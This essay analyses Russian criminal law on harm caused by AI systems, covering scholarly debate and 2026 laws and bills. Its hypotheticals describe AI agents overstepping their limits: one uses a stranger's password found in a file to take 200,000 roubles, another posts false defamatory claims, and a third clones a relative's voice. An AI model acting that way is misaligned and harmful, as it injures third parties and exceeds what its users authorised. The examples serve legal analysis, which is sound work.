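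Dremliuga and colleagues mention "harsh criticism" of Hallevy's ideas without saying who made it or what it was. The only point in his work that they call indisputable is that a legal system may recognise whatever it chooses as a subject of law, which is also their own central claim. This is weaker than Hallevy's argument that courts should hold an AI system liable once it meets the existing requirements. They accept only that a state could choose to create such liability, which leaves the present law unchanged until the state acts.

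The 2019 paper's other conclusion, that people have no moral duty to recognise AI, answers Hallevy only in part. It concerns whether humans owe AI systems legal capacity, but punishment is a burden, and a legislature might impose it to protect the public without owing the system anything. Rejecting Hallevy's proposal on moral grounds would require discussing whether a machine can deserve blame or what punishing it would achieve, and the paper discusses neither.

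Russia does not convict companies, which is the biggest problem for Hallevy's analogy between companies and AI. Dremliuga and colleagues mention this only in brackets and draw no conclusion from it. The analogy is an appeal to consistency, so a French or American lawyer who accepts the punishment of companies has to explain why AI is different, but a Russian lawyer can reply that criminal law applies to neither, because neither has a mind of its own that could be guilty.

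In Russia, comparing AI systems to companies can even work against Hallevy. Companies cannot be criminally liable there, so if an AI system is legally like a company, it should also stay outside the Criminal Code. A legislature also could not simply extend existing rules from companies to machines, because Russian criminal law has no settled method for attributing a state of mind to an organisation and no criminal penalties designed for one. Other countries' experience still shows that criminal liability for non-humans is technically possible. If Russia adopted it for companies, this objection to Hallevy would largely disappear, though the doubts about guilt would remain.

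### A payment agent under the Criminal Code

The test applied here comes from the Russian Criminal Code, because the 2019 paper does not assess an AI system against age, sanity and will separately.

In a hypothetical case, a trading firm in Vladivostok uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers on time. One evening the firm's account doesn't have enough money to cover an invoice. The agent finds a stranger's banking password in a shared file, moves 200,000 roubles out of the stranger's account and pays the invoice. Nobody told it to do this, and neither the firm nor the developer could have foreseen it.

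Abbott and Sarch begin with a milder real case. Random Darknet Shopper was a bot that received $100 in bitcoin each week as part of an art project and spent it on an online marketplace. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the bot and its purchases. People had given the bot money to spend, whereas nobody authorised the payment agent to access the stranger's account.

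If a human employee had made the transfer, a prosecutor would consider charging them with theft from a bank account under Article 158. The outward elements of the crime look much the same when the agent makes the transfer, because the stranger has lost the money and the transfer caused the loss.

The case fails immediately because Article 19 requires the defendant to be a natural person. The legislature could remove this obstacle by adding AI systems to the article, but it would then have to decide what counts as the defendant. The firm's agent may run on a model that thousands of other customers also use, so the defendant could be the model, the single copy working for the firm, or that copy together with its memory and access rights. This choice is difficult, but it does not depend on whether the agent has a mind.

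Age is also mainly a problem of wording. The minimum age for theft is 14, and the agent may have been in service for eight months. A legislature could exempt machines from the age limit, but age serves as a proxy for maturity, so the law would then need some other assurance that the system can appreciate what it is doing. It might require tests of whether the agent reliably separates authorised payments from unauthorised ones. Such tests would measure a capacity directly, as the sanity requirement is meant to do.

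The sanity requirement is an obstacle partly because of its wording and partly because of the capacity it requires. The Code defines insanity through illness, and a legislature could write a separate definition for machines. The harder problem is the capacity that definition would have to describe. An agent built on a current language model can usually explain that taking a stranger's money is theft and why it harms the victim, which is all that Hallevy's definition of knowledge requires. The Code's test is whether the offender could understand the social danger of the act. People disagree about whether a correct explanation from a machine shows understanding, and no amendment can settle that disagreement.

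The capacity for self-control is easier to test in a machine than in a human. Engineers can run the same scenario a thousand times, vary the instructions, and see whether the agent stops when the money belongs to someone else. If it usually stops, it has control in a practical sense, but if it takes the money every time, that looks more like a defect than a choice. Whether such an agent is sane is therefore disputed, though better evidence could narrow the dispute.

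Intent also involves will, and this is where its absence matters most. The agent had the goal of paying the invoice, and the stranger's loss was certain once the transfer went through. Under Hallevy's presumption, that is enough to establish intention to cause the loss, but direct intent under Article 25 also requires the offender to want the harm. Theft further requires a mercenary purpose, meaning an aim of unlawful gain for oneself or others. If wanting means having a goal and choosing steps towards it, the agent arguably qualifies, but if it means caring whether the result happens, there is no good evidence that the agent wanted anything.

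The legislature could write Hallevy's presumption into the Code by declaring that, for machines, foresight counts as intent. A court could then convict the agent. But unlike adding AI systems to Article 19, this amendment would remove the requirement that the offender wanted or accepted the harm. The agent would be guilty only because "intent" had been given a second meaning for machines.

Under the present Code, no one in the example has committed theft. The stranger can still sue the firm for unjust enrichment because his money paid the firm's debt. That claim does not depend on what the agent understood or wanted.

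## From the AI to the people behind it, 2020–2026

From 2020 onward Dremliuga wrote mainly about AI as a tool of crime, a view that requires a court to find a guilty human. In later papers he explains that this can be hard because an AI system may do something its user did not plan, for reasons its developer never wrote into it and perhaps cannot explain.

### What the user intended

With most tools, a court can infer much about the user's intent from what happened. A man who aims a rifle at his neighbour and fires will struggle to convince a court that he did not want to hit him, because the rifle makes no choices.

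*The Concept of Culpability in Criminal Law and AI Systems* argues that courts cannot rely on the traditional approach of inferring intent from the criminal's actions when the tool is an AI system that, in some sense, "has its own designed cognition and will". The paper calls on courts and legislators to reconsider how they establish guilt in such cases.

Suppose a restaurant owner tells an AI agent to win customers back from a competitor, and the agent posts false claims that the competitor knowingly sells spoiled meat. The owner may have wanted this, expected something like it and not cared, trusted the agent's safeguards too much, or never imagined it. The posts would look the same in all four cases. But defamation under Article 128.1 of the Criminal Code requires the offender to know that the information is false, so an owner who had no idea what the agent was posting has not committed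 it.

The difficulty is real but mostly concerns proof. Article 25 defines intent by what the offender knew and wanted, which applies equally well to the restaurant owner and the man with the rifle. Courts already face a similar problem when a businessman tells an employee to "deal with" a competitor. They may have better evidence against the user of an AI agent, such as the written instruction, the agent's log of its steps, and signs that the owner read its reports and let it continue. The problem of proof is a good reason for courts to look at different evidence, but less reason for the legislature to change the definition of intent.

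The problem also gets harder as the user leaves more to the system. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Purposes*, which Dremliuga wrote alone in 2021, cites press reports of what appears to be the same voice-cloning fraud that Antonova describes, a $76 million theft using deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries of a person's face or voice), and a drone that crashed in Mexico while delivering drugs. In these cases people use machines to carry out their own plans, so their intent is easy to see. The cases are good evidence that AI is useful to criminals, but they do not test the claim about a system's own will.

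### What the developer should have foreseen

The 2020 paper discusses negligence from the point of view of the developer, who can influence an AI system and anticipate the harm it may cause. It argues that freeing developers from all criminal liability for their products would have very bad social consequences, and so would requiring them to take every potential harm into account. It concludes that the law should find a balance between the two, and that the current legal framework is not suited to establishing guilt when AI is the tool.

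Article 26 already limits carelessness to harm that a person should and could have foreseen. A developer is therefore not liable for harm that nobody in his position could have predicted, but he cannot escape liability just because the software performed the harmful act.

The article does not settle how much a developer should foresee. A court can judge a driver by the traffic rules and a surgeon by clinical standards. It has much less guidance for deciding which tests a developer should have run before releasing an AI agent, or how rare a dangerous failure must be before release is acceptable. The paper's criticism of the legal framework is more convincing when applied to these missing standards than to the Code's definition of negligence.

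Even with better standards, negligence would be enough for only some offences. Article 109 punishes causing death by negligence, so a developer whose careless work led a medical system to kill a patient could face prosecution. But a developer whose carelessness led a system to empty people's bank accounts would not be guilty of theft, because there is no offence of negligent theft.

### Training, autonomy and opacity

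In his 2021 paper, Dremliuga considers it less reasonable to hold the programmer liable for harm caused by a modern AI system, because developers train these systems instead of programming them.

In a conventional program, someone wrote the rule that produced the result, and an expert can often find the faulty line of code. In a trained system, developers choose the data, the goal and the structure of the network, and training then adjusts a very large number of numerical values. Dremliuga cites a 2017 paper on a program that learned the game of Go without human examples. The program's developers did not choose its moves and could not have listed them in advance.

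This seems to conflict with the 2020 paper, which describes the developer as able to anticipate harm. The two are compatible if the developer's fault lies outside the code. A company that trains a system still decides what to test, which warning signs to take seriously, what access the system gets and when to release it, and a single programmer may have had no part in those decisions. Training therefore makes it harder to blame the person who wrote the software, but it does little to excuse the people who released it knowing how it behaved.

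Dremliuga then considers which properties of AI affect how dangerous a crime is to society. One is autonomy, the ability to act and make decisions independently of humans. Another is opacity, the difficulty of finding out how a system reached its output, which he traces to several causes:

- The law may protect the algorithm, the source code or the trained network as intellectual property or a state secret.
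- Understanding the code and structure of a system takes special knowledge and skills.
- Some systems work in ways that are beyond human understanding.

These causes create different problems in court. A legislature can reduce secrecy by giving investigators access. Courts already deal with a lack of knowledge by appointing experts. But if even the experts cannot explain why the system acted as it did, a prosecutor will find it hard to prove that the developer could have foreseen that particular act.

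But opacity can also count against a developer. If he knows that he cannot explain a system, has seen it behave dangerously and still releases it with a few untested safeguards, he may be reckless in the narrow Russian sense, because he had no good grounds for relying on those safeguards. To prove this, a prosecutor would need to show what the developer had seen and what he did about it, but would not need to explain how the network works internally.

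Dremliuga also argues from the offender's psychology that using AI makes a crime more dangerous to society. He describes the program as a kind of buffer between the criminal and the victim. The criminal feels safe because he never has to meet the victim, and anonymity helps him pose as someone else, hide from justice and avoid public condemnation.

However, the buffer is not specific to AI. A fraudster who phones pensioners from another country never meets them either, and can also hide his name. AI makes impersonation more convincing and lets a fraudster deceive many people at once, which are better reasons for treating such crimes as more serious. Little research is available to test the argument. Rashitkhanov (2026), in *The Transformation of Crime under the Influence of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that too few studies had examined how AI affects crime.

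### AI as the target

In 2023 Dremliuga and Korobeev published *Criminal Infringement on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on crimes that target AI systems. Mosechkin lists it as a source in *The Social Conditionality of Criminal-Law Protection* (2025), where he argues that the Criminal Code does not fully cover such attacks.

His examples are sabotage of a system's training and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make the system go wrong. Chapter 28 of the Code, on computer crime, covers matters such as unlawful access to computer information and malicious programs. A man who wears a printed pattern that makes a face-recognition camera mistake him for someone else has not broken into anything, and neither has someone who publishes misleading web pages in the hope that a developer will train on them. Mosechkin concludes that some attacks fall outside Articles 272 to 274.2 and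 proposes new offences that protect AI directly.

Mosechkin also wants to make it a crime to create AI for criminal purposes, or to create or train a system improperly if this has grave consequences. The second offence is close to the solution sought in the 2020 paper, since it would punish some careless developers without making them answer for every harm. He sensibly insists that comprehensive regulation accompany it, because a court cannot decide that training was improper until there are rules on how to do it properly.

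In 2019 Mosechkin examined whether AI could become a new kind of offender. His 2025 proposals, like Dremliuga's later papers, concern what people do with AI or to it.

### The payment agent's user and developer

The trading firm's payment agent took 200,000 roubles from a stranger's account to pay an invoice, and neither the firm nor the developer could have foreseen it. Both are therefore innocent under Article 28, but slightly different facts would change the result.

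If the firm's manager had told the agent to pay on time from any account it could get into, he would have wanted the firm to benefit from other people's money, and the agent would have been his tool. A prosecutor could charge him with theft even if he did not know whose account the agent would use.

The case is harder if the manager gave no such instruction, but had seen the agent use someone else's password a week earlier and left it running. His indifference resembles indirect intent. But theft also requires an aim of unlawful gain, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the manager was counting on the agent to do it again. The 2020 paper raises concerns about this kind of case, because the transfer itself is almost no evidence of what the manager wanted.

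Suppose the developer's own tests had shown the agent trying passwords it found in shared files, and the developer sold it without fixing the problem. He should have foreseen, and perhaps did foresee, that it might take money. If he merely hoped that customers would keep their passwords out of its reach, he was negligent, which is not enough for theft. Dremliuga's shift from the machine to its makers therefore does not guarantee that a criminal court can convict anyone, even when somebody was clearly at fault.

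### Other Russian positions

Antonova also regards AI as only a tool or means of crime, and she is more specific about who should be held responsible for the harm. The developer or manufacturer is responsible if a mistake in design or production caused the harm and he was careless or reckless. An intruder is responsible if he broke into the system and changed how it worked, and a developer is responsible if he deliberately built the system to cause harm. She accepts that in all three situations it may be hard to identify the person whose conduct was the main cause and to prove the causal link.

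Her scheme relies on Mosechkin's earlier view that AI follows fairly strict rules, which Dremliuga's point about training undermines. A trained system can cause harm without anyone making an identifiable mistake, breaking into it or meaning any harm, and this case fits none of her three situations. She does not cite Dremliuga, though both worked in Vladivostok and her article appeared in the same journal as his and Korobeev's paper on evidence, one issue later.

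Antonova accepts that the answer could change in future, when a system might decide for itself to cause harm. She agrees with scholars who think AI could be liable only if legislation gave it legal capacity and someone established its "technical" capacity. Lawyers would also have to work out what guilt means for AI. Denisov and Russkevich go further and expect AI to become a full subject. Dremliuga's view that a state may recognise whatever it likes is compatible with their prediction but is not evidence for it.

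Kufleva's objection to separating the subject of crime from the subject of criminal liability also applies here. If Russia separated the two, a court could say that the payment agent committed the theft and then punish the manager for it. This would be hard to reconcile with Article 5, under which people answer only for their own guilt. Dremliuga avoids the problem by looking for guilt in the human who would bear the punishment.

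Uvarkin's 2026 distinction between a person's autonomy and an AI system's also fits Dremliuga's later work fairly well. In the 2021 paper, autonomy means only that a system can act and decide without a human, which a machine can do without setting its own ends. Dremliuga uses this autonomy to assess how dangerous a person's crime is. The 2020 paper's reference to a system's "will", even qualified by "in some sense", is harder to reconcile with Uvarkin's view.

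### Russian laws and bills

Russia now has a general law on AI, but it does not settle who is criminally liable for harm. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, report that the Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it at third reading on 8 July 2026. The law has just 13 articles and links its main obligations to large foundational models. It took effect on 1 September 2026, according to AI Atlas' *Russia*, an entry in an Oxford University guide to AI in criminal justice. Kulikov and Kapranov wrote in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* in July that the law sets out general concepts and principles and leaves for later the question of who will answer for what AI does.

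A draft of the law was more detailed, giving separate duties to the developer of a model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and the user, according to the law firm KKMP. A company that used someone else's model through a programming interface was an operator, so the trading firm in the payment example would probably have been one. Even if such duties carry no criminal penalty themselves, they help a court in a criminal case decide what a person should have foreseen.

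Proposals to amend the Criminal Code itself mostly concern punishment. In June 2026 the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that investigates serious crimes, called for changes to Article 63, according to *Argumenty i Fakty*. Article 63 lists aggravating circumstances, and a court cannot add to the list. Several proposals followed within three months.

| Proposal | What would increase the punishment | Stage |
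|---|---|---|
| Bill by deputies of the LDPR party and two senators | Using AI-made video, audio or images that imitate a real person's words or actions, or show an invented person | Reached the Duma in July 2026 |
| Investigative Committee draft | Using information technology, AI, VPNs or proxy servers | Draft ready in July 2026 |
| Interior Ministry proposal | Using AI in crimes such as defamation, creating malicious programs and unlawful access to information | Ministry drafting bills in September 2026 |

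*Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, the parliament's newspaper, named the sponsors of the first bill. On 12 August *Vedomosti* reported that a bill on crimes committed with AI and deepfakes, possibly the same one, had reached the Duma. Vesti reported on the Investigative Committee's draft, and Lenta.ru reported on the Interior Ministry's proposal. The news site 7 Dney reported that the Interior Ministry was working on its bills with the Justice Ministry.

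All three proposals treat AI as something a human offender uses, and none would make it a defendant. The reasoning is similar to Dremliuga's 2021 argument that AI can make a person's crime more dangerous. Antonova had also suggested in 2022 that legislators could consider heavier punishment if AI substantially affected the danger of such crimes.

Kozlova reported in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* in July that the deepfake bill had met resistance. The government pointed out that other legislation did not yet regulate deepfakes, so putting the term into criminal law could lead courts to decide cases incorrectly. The Supreme Court noted that few criminal cases had involved AI. It preferred to include the use of deepfakes in the definition of particular offences, such as fraud, or to treat it as a feature that makes those offences more serious.

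An aggravating circumstance under Article 63 can apply to almost any crime, but it only raises the sentence within the range the Code already sets for the offence. Under the Supreme Court's approach, the legislature could instead set a higher range for fraud with a deepfake without changing the ranges for other crimes. The Code already treats internet use this way, with heavier penalties for many offences if the offender used an information network.

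The Supreme Court has the better argument. A cloned voice makes fraud more dangerous because it helps deceive the victim, but a burglar who asks a chatbot to translate a street sign is no more dangerous than one who uses a dictionary. The deepfake bill at least covers only forged people and forged conduct, while the Investigative Committee's draft is much broader. The committee's chairman, Alexander Bastrykin, defended the draft by saying that criminals could use such technologies even in murder or in driving someone to suicide. That may justify punishing those uses, but it does not show that AI makes every crime worse.

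In September, Senator Artem Sheikin said, again in *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, that the purposeful use of AI to increase the scale of a crime could count as aggravating, but that the law had to define the conditions precisely. The word "purposeful" matters most when the AI system chooses the method. If a fraudster tells an agent to get money out of a pensioner, and the agent imitates her grandson's voice without the fraudster's knowledge, he intended the fraud but not the deepfake. Unless a court can show that he knew about the imitation or at least accepted it, increasing his sentence for it would punish him for the agent's choice.
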